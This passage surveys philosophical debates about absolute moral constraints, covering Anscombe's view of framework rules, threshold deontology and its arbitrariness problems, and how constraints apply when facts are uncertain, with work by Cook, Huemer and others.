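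Unlike a framework rule, the rule against fouling in basketball sets a penalty, and a player may sensibly give away a free throw to stop an opponent from scoring. A heavier penalty would not make it a framework rule. If a player who committed a certain foul lost every future game, the foul would never be worth committing, but the penalty would still be something to weigh against the benefit. Bierson thinks absolutists make this mistake when they give constraints lexical priority, a view that also causes trouble under risk. They make the penalty for murder infinitely heavy, whereas Anscombe's rule does not allow murder to be weighed at all.

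Some critics call this a refusal to think about hard cases. Bierson replies that a chess player who won't discuss the advantages of an illegal move understands what a rule is and is not being evasive. Not everyone needs to check the rules consciously before each decision. A novice thinks how useful a move would be and then remembers that it is illegal, while an expert considers only legal moves. Anscombe thought virtue works similarly. A clever miser can recognise that a suggestion is mean, but a generous person brushes it aside or never thinks of it.

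If Anscombe was right, it is not irrational to refuse to push the large man off the bridge to prevent the villain's five killings. A chess player who could stop five illegal moves at other tables by making one herself has no reason within the game to do so. The five people on the track still matter, and their deaths would be as great an evil as his. You have every reason to shout a warning or look for a brake, but pushing him is not one of the options whose benefits you may compare. Bruns would ask what matters more than the five people's lives, and Anscombe would reject the question because it assumes something has to outweigh them. Anyone who finds the question reasonable will feel that she has described a refusal to weigh without justifying it.

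Other moral theories share this structure with absolutism. Bierson notes that once Moore knows an act would have the best results, he doesn't ask whether some other consideration outweighs that. A threshold deontologist who would kill one person to save a thousand, but not to save five, likewise doesn't weigh the rule that sets the threshold against other considerations. Almost every moral theory, then, has a framework rule, though theories differ on what that rule is.

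A framework rule can also take account of consequences. If someone catches fire and you grab a neighbour's rug to smother the flames, Anscombe thought you neither wrong the neighbour nor commit theft, because property exists to serve human needs and the owner's claim lapses in an emergency. Bierson imagines a thief who could use a stolen magical fishing net to provide twenty million lobster dinners for people who already have enough to eat. A threshold deontologist might have to allow this if the total pleasure were great enough. For Anscombe it would still be theft, since nobody needs the dinners. She thought that no emergency could cancel our right to life, because that right, unlike property, does not depend on our usefulness to other people.

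### Defining murder without calling it wrong

A rule against murder is useful only if people can tell which killings are murder. Stuchlik explains why an absolutist cannot define murder as wrongful killing, as many people would. The rule is supposed to let someone reason that a killing would be murder and refrain for that reason. If "murder" meant wrongful killing, they would already have to know that the killing was wrong, so calling it murder would add nothing. Everyone would also agree that murder is always wrong, even people who defend the bombing of Hiroshima, because those people would deny that the bombing was murder.

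Anscombe defined murder in terms of responsibility instead. On Stuchlik's reconstruction, a murderer causes someone's death, is accountable for it, and has no answer that removes the guilt. "I was sleepwalking" and "I had no duty to save him" are possible answers, and "I didn't intend his death" is sometimes one. "It saved five other people" is never an answer when the killer intentionally killed an innocent person. Intentional killings of innocent people are the hard core of murder, and around them is a blurred area of unintended killings, some of which are also murder. An arsonist who burns down a house for the insurance money, without caring whether anyone is inside, is a murderer if somebody dies. But suppose a man is driving a bomb out of town when a policeman jumps onto his car and blocks his view. If the driver swerves to shake the policeman off, knowing that this might kill him, and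 it does, nobody would call the driver a murderer.

Wrongness can still seem to be part of the meaning of "murder". A man who serves his wife petrol, reasonably believing that it is gin, has not murdered her, which suggests that a killing with any justification or excuse isn't murder. Stuchlik replies that murder involves guilt towards the victim, which is not the same as being wrong all things considered. A philosopher who approves of killing an innocent person to save five is saying that it is sometimes justified to incur the guilt of murder, which may be false but isn't contradictory.

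We also sometimes ask whether a killing was justified before deciding whether to call it murder, as when a raid on a factory kills people who live nearby. Stuchlik accepts this for unintended killings but denies that it holds for intentional killings of the innocent.

Capital punishment and tyrannicide are harder cases, because these killings are intentional and people who approve of them deny that they are murder. Anscombe's solution was the idea of a title to kill, meaning authority to kill someone because of who they are in relation to the killer, not because of the good it would do. If there is a title to kill tyrants, "he was a tyrant" can answer a charge of murder. Someone who kills a rich uncle to escape financial ruin cannot give this kind of answer, because nobody claims a title to kill uncles and the only defence left is the need for money. Anscombe thought that genuine titles come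 from civil authority and cover only people who are not innocent.

Applying this definition still requires moral judgement. People lose their innocence in war by taking part in something unjust, so we have to know which attacks are unjust, as well as which claims to a right to kill are genuine. But we can recognise the central cases of murder without adding up the benefits of a particular killing, and an absolutist needs to be able to do this if the check is to come before any weighing. This is not enough for someone who wants the principle to rest on no other moral claims.

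### Whether anyone has to accept the framework

A chess player can always stop playing. If there is a large prize or someone's life depends on the game, a player might have a good reason to cheat, and telling them that the move is illegal would be beside the point. Why, then, couldn't someone step outside the rule against murder when thousands of lives depend on it?

Anscombe's answer, as Bierson presents it, is that the rules of chess let us judge something only as a chess move, so we can step back and judge it as a human action. When we apply moral rules, we are already judging it as a human action, and we cannot step back any further. This may show that nobody can opt out of morality, but it does not show what the rules of morality are. A utilitarian could say with as much justification that nobody can opt out of maximising happiness. Bierson says he is explaining Anscombe's view, not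 arguing that it is correct.

The comparison with games has another weakness. A chess player who says "you can't do that" can cite a rule of chess, but Teichmann finds no further rule to support the claim that certain acts may not even appear among a person's options. He suggests that a just person instead has a habit of excluding them and a settled intention not to do them. But this habit still has to be shown to be a virtue. Leaving your flat in a mess is untidy whatever your motive, yet a tidy secret agent might do it to convince enemy spies that he has become an alcoholic, so tidy people do not rule out untidiness in advance. Similarly, even if executing an innocent man is always unjust, it does not follow that a good person must always rule it out.

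Teichmann's answer is about the burden of proof. Nobody can prove that no reason could ever justify executing an innocent person. Nobody can prove that aliens have never abducted an American and brought them back, either, but it is still sensible to say that nothing will make you believe they have. He compares such convictions to the "hinge propositions" that readers of Ludwig Wittgenstein discuss, which stay fixed while we question other things. An absolutist can reject each case that opponents suggest and then ask for a better one. Nagel, in *War and Massacre*, gives this stubbornness some support when he warns that people who can't explain the limits on warfare may abandon sound intuitions for criteria whose rationale is merely more obvious.

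The comparison with alien abduction makes the absolutist's position look stronger than it is, however. Nearly all sensible people who look into the abduction stories reject them, but sensible people disagree about killing one innocent person to prevent a nuclear explosion, and Parfit thought most would accept the killing. An absolutist can keep the conviction despite this disagreement, but can't claim that everyone with common sense shares it.

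Anscombe did not claim to have shown why a person needs to be just. Plato and Aristotle thought people need the virtues to flourish, but she believed philosophy still lacked the account of human nature and flourishing that would make this convincing. She admitted that it is hard to describe someone who is in pain, hungry and friendless as flourishing. A believer in divine law can say more simply that God forbids injustice and that breaking his law cannot do anyone good.

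An essay in Public Discourse argues that any proof that we must never do evil, even in the worst emergency, has to appeal to a God who forbids it and governs the world. Aristotle could see that some acts are so base that nobody should consider them, but he did not try to prove it. If the essay is right, nonbelievers have only Aristotle's intuition. The principle would also derive its authority from God's, so it would not be foundational, though it could still come first in deliberation.

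### Never acting against a basic good

Some natural-law theorists, including John Finnis and Christopher Tollefsen, have tried to justify absolute constraints without appealing to God. They begin with a list of basic goods, such as life, friendship, play and aesthetic experience, which make up human well-being and are the ultimate reasons for everything we do. In a passage that the Public Discourse essay quotes and criticises, Tollefsen says that we should be open to all these goods in everyone. We can't pursue them all at once, but we can obey what he considers morality's core prohibition, which is against deliberately damaging or destroying any instance of a basic good.

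Finnis connects the basic goods to the prohibition by arguing that the goods are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale measures one instance against another. If so, nobody can say that the surgeon in Transplant would produce more good than he destroys. The consequentialist's calculation would be senseless rather than merely difficult, and we could say for certain only that the killing attacks a basic good.

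This is a serious objection to anyone who claims to have measured the total good. But if we can't rank two options, it doesn't follow that one of them is forbidden. In Teichmann's example, a rug seller wants £50, and you offer him either that or an invitation to your daughter's wedding. He has no common scale for money and weddings, yet he could sensibly accept either. To show that the surgeon may not kill, Finnis has to add that intentionally destroying one life is a worse response to the value of life than letting five people die, and this is the constraint he set out to justify.

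The essay in Public Discourse objects that Tollefsen's rule produces too many absolutes. If the value of life means that we must never intentionally kill, the value of aesthetic experience should mean that we must never destroy a work of art or interrupt someone who is looking at a painting. Tollefsen could reply that the basic good is the experience, not the painting. This might answer the objection about destroying art, but not the one about interrupting someone. A parent who takes away a novel at bedtime intends to stop the child from enjoying it. Perhaps the parent is only postponing a good, not attacking it, but it is hard to say where postponing ends and attacking begins without relying on our prior belief that the parent does nothing wrong.

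The rule also forbids more than the principle about innocent people, because it protects the basic goods in everyone, including soldiers, tyrants and murderers. Taken literally, it forbids the executions and battlefield killings that Anscombe thought the state could authorize. Theorists of this school largely accept this, and say that soldiers may use deadly force only to stop an attack, without intending to kill. This position is consistent, but it makes the theory depend even more heavily on the distinction between intended and foreseen deaths, and therefore on a solution to the closeness problem.

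### Reasons that exclude other reasons

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz showed how one consideration might take priority over another without outweighing it. In an example from *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975), Colin promises his wife that he will make decisions about their son's education only in the son's interests. A private school would cost so much that Colin couldn't leave his job to write a book. His wish to write it is still a reason against the school, but because of his promise he should not act on that reason. Raz called the promise an exclusionary reason, a reason not to act on certain other reasons.

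This helps explain how duties differ from other considerations. Heuer (2023), in *The Point of Exclusionary Reasons*, doubts that obligations are just stronger than other reasons, since breaking a promise can be trivial and other reasons can be weighty. She also doubts that obligations are conclusive, since they can conflict. If promises exclude some reasons instead of outweighing them, even a trivial promise can settle what to do when the only reasons against keeping it are ones it excludes.

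Someone could use Raz's idea to say that the surgeon has a reason not to act on the five patients' need for organs. To make the constraint absolute, they would have to add that this reason excludes *every* benefit, however great, which the idea of exclusion does not require. Colin's promise excludes his literary ambitions, but presumably not an emergency in which the money for the school fees would save someone's life. *Authority, Excluded Reasons and Moral Conflict* goes further, arguing that even a reason excluded by a legitimate authority's directive can defeat the directive if it is weighty enough. Himma (2024), in *The Practical Otiosity of Exclusionary Reasons*, argues that exclusionary reasons are never needed in deliberation.

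Another question is what exclusion does to a reason. The American legal philosopher Michael Moore, a longstanding critic of exclusionary reasons, debated them with Raz in the 1980s. In *Requiem for a Concept*, he recalls three formal debates and a seminar on deontological obligation that the two taught together in 1989. That year Raz made clear that exclusionary reasons concern motives. They tell you not to be guided by certain other reasons, but they do not stop those reasons from counting in favour of an act. On this interpretation, the five patients' lives would still count in favour of killing the healthy one, and might even make it the act that the surgeon has most reason to do. He would only be forbidden to do it *for their sake*, whereas an absolutist needs to rule out the killing itself.

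Anscombe's rule excludes acts rather than reasons. The surgeon may not consider killing the healthy patient, but the five patients' need still counts in full towards anything else he could do for them. The absolutist could say instead that exclusion cancels the force of their need, but the need must keep some force, because it is an excellent reason to ask another hospital for organs.

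## Weighing constraints and setting thresholds

Suppose that nuclear devices are about to kill everyone from Washington to Boston. A man named Janik can disarm them only with a detonator hidden inside an innocent bystander, who will die if he removes it. Johnson (2019), in *How Deontologists Can Be Moderate (and Why They Should Be)*, contrasts Janik with a surgeon who could kill one healthy patient to save five. An absolutist says that both must refuse to kill. Many people agree about the surgeon but can't believe that Janik should let millions die. This is the catastrophe objection to absolute constraints.

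Some absolutists accept the result. Kant quoted with approval the Latin saying *fiat iustitia, pereat mundus*, "let justice be done though the world perish", though in his own German version only the world's rogues perish. An absolutist can add that whoever planted the devices would be responsible for the deaths. But the objection is just as strong if the threat is an epidemic and the bystander's body contains the only cure. Nozick took no side, and said in a footnote that he hoped largely to avoid the question.

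Other philosophers have tried to avoid choosing between keeping the constraint and saving the millions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bernard Williams thought that such situations lie beyond morality and even beyond reason, and that we just act in them. Another suggestion is that Janik would act wrongly by killing the bystander but would deserve praise for it. The encyclopedia objects that this leaves him without guidance, because he doesn't know whether to avoid doing wrong or to do the praiseworthy thing.

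Pruss (2022) describes how absolutists could let the number of people saved matter in some cases. Pruss has argued that pushing the large man off the footbridge is wrong because it endangers his life without his consent, even if it isn't an intentional killing. An absolutist could then say that endangering him is wrong when it saves five people but not when it saves five hundred, while intentionally killing an innocent person is always wrong.

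How much of a concession this is depends on the closeness problem. Janik needs only the detonator, so if the person on the bridge doesn't intend a death, Janik doesn't either. The absolute prohibition then no longer applies to Janik's case, which made it so hard to accept. But it also no longer applies to the surgeon, who needs only the organs, so a large enough number of patients might justify what he does.

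### Duties that can be outweighed

W. D. Ross rejected absolute constraints. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), he listed several basic duties, including keeping promises, making amends for past wrongs, doing good and not harming others. He regarded each as a pro tanto duty. He thought the duty not to harm people was stricter than the duty to help them, so in general we should not kill one person to keep another alive. But a weaker duty can still outweigh a stricter one when enough is at stake.

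Ross used an example about promises to show how this differs from consequentialism. Suppose keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good, while breaking it would let you produce 1,001 for somebody else. A consequentialist who counts only these units must say you should break the promise. Ross thought only a much larger difference could justify breaking it. On his view, good results can outweigh a duty even though the duty doesn't derive from them.

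The encyclopedia distinguishes two ways of understanding duties of this kind. On the first, they are only evidence about what we ought to do, and no longer matter once we know the answer. On the second, a duty keeps some force even when other considerations outweigh it, and may require an apology or compensation. The second fits Janik's case better, because even if he ought to kill the bystander, he still owes the bystander's family something that he would not owe if he had disarmed the devices by cutting a wire.

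Ross left the weighing to judgement, so his view gives no number of lives that would justify Janik. On his view, one also cannot check the principle before looking at the benefits.

### Fixed and sliding thresholds

Threshold deontology keeps more of the absolutist's view, because in ordinary cases the constraint settles the matter without any weighing. *Deontology at the Threshold* (Alexander 2000) criticises the version held by Michael Moore, who called himself a threshold deontologist in a 1989 article on torture.

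We can state two forms of the view using *n*, the number of innocent people who will die unless the agent commits a certain wrong.

- **Fixed threshold:** the agent may commit the wrong only if *n* ≥ *T*, where *T* is the same number for every wrong.
- **Sliding threshold:** the agent may commit the wrong only if *n* ≥ *T*(*g*), where *g* is the gravity of the wrong and *T*(*g*) rises as *g* rises.

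The fixed form is simpler but hard to believe. If *T* is 1,000 and there is a constraint against lying, you would have to let 999 people die rather than tell a lie. On a sliding scale, the threshold might be one life for a lie, twenty for breaking someone's arm and a thousand for killing. Most threshold deontologists hold something like this, according to Cook's *Three Worries about Moderate Deontology* (2017).

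The notation also makes it easier to compare other views about killing one innocent person. A consequentialist who looks only at the number of deaths sets *T* at two. Nagel once mentioned fifty as an example. Anscombe would have objected to saying that an absolutist sets *T* at infinity, because this turns a framework rule into a very heavy weight. In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) argues that views which give constraints infinite weight also face problems when an agent is unsure whether a constraint applies.

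Threshold deontologists can still keep something close to the idea that the principle comes before the benefits. If the threshold for killing one person is about 1,000 lives saved, a surgeon who could save five patients by killing one knows immediately that he is far below it, so, like an absolutist, he doesn't have to compare five lives with one.

Setting a threshold also requires deciding which benefits other than saving lives count towards it. Samantha Brennan, whose account Cook discusses, proposes two restrictions. Each person who benefits must have more than a trivial amount at stake, so preventing minor headaches, however many, cannot help justify a killing. At least one of these people must also stand to lose as much as the victim.

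Cook objects to the second restriction with a case in which removing one person's arm would save a million people from losing a thumb. None of them stands to lose an arm, so Brennan's account forbids the removal. But if one more person would otherwise lose an arm, the restriction no longer rules this out and all million thumbs can count, which is a strange result. Cook thinks even headaches count a little, though probably never enough by themselves to justify a killing. He can't also hold that each headache adds the same small amount, because then some number of them would reach any threshold.

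### One life short

Suppose the threshold for killing someone is 1,000 lives saved. A bomb will destroy a village of 999 people, and Janik can stop it only by killing a bystander whom the bomb doesn't threaten. He must let the villagers die. If the village had 1,000 people, he would be permitted to kill the bystander to save them.

Suppose a motorist is driving past, well outside the range of the blast, and Janik can put up a false diversion sign that will send her into the village. This would raise the number of people in danger from 999 to 1,000, which meets the threshold, so he may then kill the bystander and stop the bomb. The motorist will drive home unhurt, and one person will die instead of 999. The threshold therefore seems to give Janik a reason to put an innocent person in danger.

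In Alexander's original example, which Cook recounts, torture becomes permissible once 100 people are in danger. A terrorist has hidden a bomb and 99 hostages, and will reveal where they are only if the police torture his innocent mother. The police trick a man in a wheelchair into moving close to the bomb, which brings the number to 100. He was already at some risk of injury from the explosion, so the trick may even leave him better off. The police have to deceive him rather than ask for his help, because people should not be able to make torture permissible by volunteering to be in danger.

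Cook replies that the police may not lure the man, because they would be using him to use somebody else. Saving a hundred lives justifies one breach of a constraint, but the police would need to commit two. Cook would allow both breaches to save a million lives, but in that case nobody would need to lure anyone.

He also points out that luring the man doesn't save 100 people from death, because without it 99 would have died and one might have been hurt. This suggests a more general answer, that Janik could count only the people who would have died if he had carried out no part of his plan. The motorist would then have been safe, so the plan as a whole saves 999 people and falls short of the threshold.

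This takes away Janik's reason to put up the sign, but the case is still odd if the motorist takes a wrong turning by herself, because Janik may then kill the bystander. The 999 villagers ought to hope that a stranger gets lost on their road, since one more person in danger would save all their lives. Any view with a sharp threshold has this consequence, whatever its rule on deceiving people.

### Counting lives past the threshold

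Once *n* reaches 1,000, it is still unclear how Janik should reason. Michael Moore compared a threshold to a dam, an image he credited to Joseph Raz. Water builds up behind the dam without effect until it reaches the top and spills over. Someone who takes the image literally may think that only the lives above the threshold count toward justifying the harm, and that the others only help to reach the threshold.

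Alexander uses a second torture case to show why this is troubling. A terrorist has hidden 100 hostages in different places, each with a bomb. The police torture his mother, and he gives them the location of one hostage. Only 99 are now in danger, which is below the threshold, so it seems that the police have to stop. They would then have tortured an innocent woman and saved only one person, which the threshold was supposed to forbid. The other 99 would have counted only toward meeting the threshold.

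Cook answers that the police should continue. The torture was justified because the whole process would save 100 people, and stopping early would remove the justification. If the terrorist was going to reveal only fifty locations, the torture was never permissible. This is sensible, but it makes the permission depend on the past. A second police force that has 99 hostages to save from the beginning would face the same choice as the first force does after its first rescue, yet it may not start. A deontologist can accept this, since past events such as promises often affect what we ought to do, but then the number of lives at stake now is not enough to determine whether torture is permissible.

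How to count matters even more when saving everyone would require several killings. The table shows three ways of extending a threshold of 1,000. Each entry is the largest number of innocent people an agent may kill if killing that many is the only way to save everyone at risk.

| People at risk | Consequentialism takes over | One killing for each person from the thousandth onward | One killing for every 1,000 people |
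|---|---|---|---|
| 999 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 999 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,500 | 1,499 | 501 | 1 |
| 2,000 | 1,999 | 1,001 | 2 |

Threshold deontologists often say that consequentialism "takes over" when the results are bad enough. Taken literally, this means that Janik may not kill one person to save 999, but may kill 999 to save 1,000. The dam image gives a better result at 1,000 but allows 501 killings when 1,500 people are at risk. Few people attracted to thresholds would accept either result. The last column is much closer to what they seem to have in mind, because there the constraint protects the second victim as strongly as the first.

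Even this version leaves Alexander with a puzzle about victims. Suppose saving 100 hostages justifies torturing one person, and the police torture both the terrorist's brother and his sister because they aren't sure that torturing one will be enough. They have tortured one person too many, but whose right did they violate? Cook says the moral harm is impersonal, so it doesn't belong to either of them. Deontologists have reason to resist this answer, since constraints are attractive partly because they explain why particular victims have a complaint. It seems better to say that the police wronged both, because they had no justification for a plan that included torturing two people.

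### Whether this is consequentialism with weights

Someone who accepts a killing only if it saves at least 1,000 lives appears to be weighing after all. Suppose Janik counts each death he allows as 1 and a killing he commits himself as 999.5. Letting people die is then less bad than killing the bystander if 999 are at risk, but worse if 1,000 are. If he always chooses the smaller total, he will never violate the threshold.

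The encyclopedia, citing Amartya Sen, says that perhaps every sliding threshold is equivalent in this way to a form of consequentialism that gives extra weight to the agent's own acts. The extra weight has to be agent-relative, because if killings by other people also counted as 999.5, Janik would have to kill one person whenever this prevented two murders, and the constraint would disappear.

The weighted version even has an advantage in the case of the motorist. Before putting up the sign, Janik can compare a total of 999 for leaving her alone with 999.5 for luring her into the village and killing the bystander. The first total is lower, so he has no reason to lure her, and he doesn't need a separate rule about which people to count.

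If the two theories agree about every case, a threshold deontologist has to say what else distinguishes them. Saul Smilansky thinks threshold deontology is a mixed view and shouldn't be called deontology. In his view, someone who would punish an innocent person to save a city may be right, but doesn't decide this as a deontologist, and should admit to being a pluralist who cares about both constraints and results. Cook replies that the two concerns are far from equal, because with a threshold of fifty or more lives, a threshold deontologist will agree with an absolutist in almost every real decision. This is true, but it shows only that threshold deontologists give constraints much more weight than results.

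Johnson argues that the constraint still applies after the agent has crossed the threshold. She compares Janik with Claudia, a rich entrepreneur who can save 10,000 people by giving a million dollars to charity. Suppose Janik also saves 10,000 people overall, by killing one bystander to stop a bomb that would kill 10,001 others. We admire Claudia if she gives the money with excitement and pride, but something is badly wrong with Janik if he feels the same way as he kills the bystander.

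According to Johnson, Janik should feel what Stephen de Wijze calls tragic-remorse. Ordinary remorse would imply that he ought to have acted differently, but regret would be too weak because he chose to kill someone. Tragic-remorse includes guilt and shame, along with some pride at having done what was necessary, and it often calls for reparations. De Wijze thinks the person who feels it has done wrong in order to do right. Johnson denies that Janik did wrong, but thinks he compromised the bystander's dignity. She offers this in answer to Alexander's charge that people become "expendable resources" once enough lives are at stake.

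Johnson's contrast convincingly describes how a decent person would react, but it is less clear that it separates the two theories. A consequentialist can also want people to feel horror at killing, because people who kill cheerfully are dangerous, and Johnson allows that consequentialists might be able to match her results. The two theories would still explain the remorse differently. For Johnson, it is a response to what Janik did to the bystander, and it would be fitting even if it had no useful effects.

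She also tries to derive thresholds from respect for persons, instead of treating them as a concession to good results. She argues that respect requires us to acknowledge everyone our choices affect, as well as to refrain from harming people. She thinks an absolutist's claim to take the 10,001 into account is insincere if no number of people could ever change his decision. In her view, saving five lives doesn't justify harming someone, because doing harm matters much more than allowing it, but saving some larger number must justify it.

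An absolutist can reasonably reply that the people in danger can affect everything else Janik does, including how hard he looks for another way to stop the bomb and what risks he takes himself. It isn't obviously insincere to give people's lives enormous importance while denying that they could justify one particular act. Even if Johnson is right, her argument shows only that there is some threshold, which might be a thousand lives or a billion. It also implies that only beings with dignity count towards the threshold. She accepts that it might be wrong to break someone's little finger to save a species of tree, unless losing the trees would harm people or animals.

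### Whether the number is arbitrary

The most familiar complaint about thresholds is that nobody can explain why the number should be 1,000 and not 900 or 2,000. Anthony Ellis, whose argument Cook presents, imagines terrorists who will blow up a plane unless you murder somebody. "Act 1" is murdering one person to save one, "Act 2" is murdering one to save two, and so on up to "Act 400". A threshold deontologist thinks that Act 1 is wrong and Act 400 is right, so murder has to become permissible somewhere in between. Ellis argues that any such point is arbitrary, because the wrongness of murder is supposed to be intrinsic, saving lives matters as an outcome, and no common scale measures one against the other.

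Cook agrees that there is no common scale. He proposes replacing the single point with a range, so that murder might be forbidden up to Act 49, permissible but not required from Act 50 to Act 100, and required after that. He suggests finding the ends of the range by asking people about many cases and averaging their judgements. The answer may differ between cultures, and he doubts that one culture's answer is closer to the truth than another's.

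The range seems to reflect our uncertainty accurately, but it replaces one unexplained point with two. The survey is less promising. Alexander says that even if nearly everyone chose 56, he would want to know why their intuition settled the matter, and Ellis calls unexplained agreement on a number "an utterly bizarre mystery". Cook replies that threshold deontology is only meant to organise common sense. But he excludes absolutists and consequentialists because their intuitions conflict with common sense, and this assumes that common sense already favours a threshold. It is also hard to believe that whether you may kill someone to save 80 people could depend on your neighbours' average answer.

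Michael Moore (2018), in *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology*, answers that thresholds look arbitrary only if we misunderstand what happens below them. He argues that the more stringent obligation prevails in every case, and that the obligation not to kill is more stringent than the obligation to save five people but less stringent than the obligation to save some much larger number. If so, a threshold is just the point at which one obligation becomes more stringent than the other, not an extra rule that deontologists added to avoid embarrassing cases.

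Moore recognises that this works only if we can say what makes an obligation stringent without already knowing which one wins. Otherwise we can't use "the more stringent obligation prevails" to locate the threshold. But an independent measure of stringency that applied to both obligations would be the common scale that Ellis said was missing. It would bring threshold deontology very close to Ross's view, which is a difficulty for anyone who wants to keep thresholds distinct from weighing.

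Another common reply is that the threshold is vague rather than arbitrary, like the line between short and tall. Floris and Timmer (2025), in *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status*, examine this reply in the debate about moral status. Many people think that a being has full moral status, and so the strongest protection against harm, if it has a property such as rationality to a sufficient degree. But it is hard to see why a small difference in degree should matter so much. Floris and Timmer argue that vagueness doesn't solve this problem, because the boundaries of a vague area are just as hard to justify as a sharp line, and because something so important shouldn't depend on an arbitrary decision within that area.

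They accept that the threshold is arbitrary and propose making it matter less. Beings just above the line should have only moderately higher status than beings just below it, and any large difference in status should depend on how far apart the beings are. A three-year-old child and a dolphin might fall close together on opposite sides, in which case the child's interests may count for more than the dolphin's, but not vastly more.

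This applies only partly to constraints. We can say that killing one person to save five is a terrible wrong, that killing one to save 999 is barely wrong, and that killing one to save 1,000 is barely permissible. Blame and punishment could follow the same gradual scale, so a small, arbitrary difference in numbers would not separate a murderer from a hero. But on this view, every additional life saved makes the killing less wrong, even far below the threshold. Benefits then count from the start, as they do for Ross, whereas threshold deontologists wanted the surgeon to be able to ignore them.

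Acts can differ slightly in moral status, but Janik either kills the bystander or doesn't. If he obeys the threshold, the 999 villagers die when they are alone, but all of them live when a motorist joins them. Calling the killing only slightly wrong in the first case makes it easier to forgive him for breaking the rule, but gives the villagers no reason why he should keep it.

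## Constraints when the facts are uncertain

Janik knows that the bystander is innocent and that only killing him will stop the explosion, but real people seldom know so much. An absolutist who says that nobody may ever kill an innocent person also has to say what to do when the person only might be innocent.

Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raised this problem in 2006 with an example that Tarsney retells in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*. A skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and you can stop him only by shooting him dead. The theory you accept requires you to kill him if he is doing this on purpose, and absolutely forbids it if he doesn't realize what he is doing. You can't tell which is true.

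Huemer points out that many absolutists would not accept that theory. For example, even an oblivious skier might not count as innocent on Anscombe's definition. Huemer prefers to discuss criminal trials, because few people deny that it is wrong to punish someone for a crime they did not commit.

### Three rules for risky acts

Suppose an act has a probability *p* of breaching an absolute constraint. Huemer considers three rules that an absolutist might adopt:

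- **No risk:** the act is wrong, whatever its benefits, if *p* is greater than 0.
- **Certainty only:** the act is wrong, whatever its benefits, only if *p* is 1. Otherwise great enough benefits can justify it.
- **Risk threshold:** the act is wrong, whatever its benefits, if *p* is above some level *t* between 0 and 1. Below *t*, great enough benefits can justify it.

The no-risk rule would forbid courts to convict anyone, since there is always some chance that the defendant is innocent. A similar rule about promises would forbid nearly everything, because almost any act might break a promise you have forgotten. Under the certainty-only rule, the constraint would almost never apply, because nobody is ever completely certain that a defendant is innocent.

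This leaves the risk threshold, which is a limit on probability, not on the number of lives at stake. Suppose *t* is 5%, so a court may convict anyone whose chance of being innocent is below 5%. Two defendants in unrelated cases each have a 4% chance of being innocent. The court may convict either of them, but if it convicts both, the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.96², or 7.84%. The table shows this chance for larger numbers of similar defendants.

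| Convictions | Average number of innocent people convicted | Chance that at least one is innocent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 4% |
| 2 | 0.08 | 7.84% |
| 10 | 0.4 | 33.5% |
| 100 | 4 | 98.3% |

If we treat the two convictions as a single course of action, it exceeds the threshold and is absolutely forbidden, even though each conviction is permissible on its own. Huemer thinks this violates a plausible principle he calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". If you may do one thing whether or not you do another, and may do the other whether or not you do the first, then you may do both. The "whether or not" clauses exclude cases where the acts interfere with each other. For example, cutting either of two wires might defuse a bomb, but cutting both might set it off.

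An absolutist could reply that trials do interfere with each other morally, because each conviction uses up some of the allowed risk. But then a juror who had already convicted someone with a 4% chance of innocence would need to be about 99% sure of the next defendant's guilt, while a new juror beside her would need to be only 95% sure. Raising the standard of proof for everyone would only delay the problem. If courts convicted only people whose chance of innocence was 0.005%, a thousandth of the threshold, the combined risk would still pass 5% after 1,026 convictions, and a large country would soon have to stop punishing anyone.

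Someone who accepts double effect might try to keep the no-risk rule by limiting the constraint to intended harm. A pilot who bombs a factory can then know that he is not breaching the constraint, because he knows what he intends even if he doesn't know who is inside. Huemer replies that this doesn't help a judge, who does intend to punish the defendant. She could say that she doesn't intend to punish an *innocent* person. But the terror bomber could likewise say that he doesn't intend to kill innocent people, because his plan would work equally well if everyone in the city turned out to be a soldier. To condemn him, a defender of double effect has to say that it is wrong to harm people intentionally when you have good reason to think they are innocent. That brings back the original problem of how good the reason must be.

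### Risks to different people

Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch answered Jackson and Smith in 2008 by arguing that deontology is concerned with individuals. On their view, the threshold limits the risk of wronging any *particular* person, and we don't add together risks to different people. Each of the hundred defendants can demand that the court be at least 95% sure of his guilt, but he can't complain that it has also convicted the other ninety-nine.

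This explains why a country may have criminal courts even though it knows that they will punish some innocent people. It also fits the idea that constraints are about what we owe to each person separately, which deontologists have other reasons to accept. The problem of combining acts now arises only when several acts threaten the same person, which is less common.

Huemer objects with a case in which a soldier, Joe, is fighting a just war and has three ways to end it. Each would save many times more lives than it would take. Suppose the threshold is 10%.

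- Joe can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian.
- He can bomb a building that contains 500 people. There is a 10% chance that they are all civilians and a 90% chance that they are all soldiers.
- He can have a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroy it with a nuclear missile. Each city contains a million innocent civilians.

Shooting the brother is clearly the least objectionable option, but it is the only one the rule absolutely forbids. Although the missile is certain to kill a million innocent people, each person in the ten cities has only a 10% chance of being killed.

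A defender of the individualist rule could add a condition forbidding any single act that is certain, or nearly certain, to wrong somebody. This would forbid the missile but not the courts, since each verdict is a separate act with a small chance of being mistaken. The condition is sensible, but it makes a great deal depend on what counts as a single act. A government would be absolutely forbidden to approve a hundred verdicts with one signature, but allowed to approve the same verdicts by signing each one separately.

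### Infinite weights and separate dimensions

Another approach is to build the constraint into decision theory, the mathematical theory of choice under risk. It usually ranks acts by expected utility, which is the average value of an act's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

EU(act) = sum over all outcomes of (probability of the outcome, given the act) × (utility of the outcome)

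Assigning infinite disutility to breaching a constraint is the obvious way to give it lexical priority, but it is flawed. It ensures that no finite benefit can make up for a breach, yet it fails even if constraints can be treated as weights, which Anscombe would have denied. Martin Smith (2025), in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, explains why with a simpler kind of priority, the view that one death is worse than any number of mild headaches.

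In his example, a patient will die without treatment, and a doctor has three medicines that would cure him. Each might cause a fatal reaction, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.01 and 0.00000001. The doctor should obviously choose the safest one. But infinity multiplied by any positive probability is still infinity, so all three have an expected utility of minus infinity, as does leaving the patient to die. Since all the options tie for best, decision theory permits all of them.

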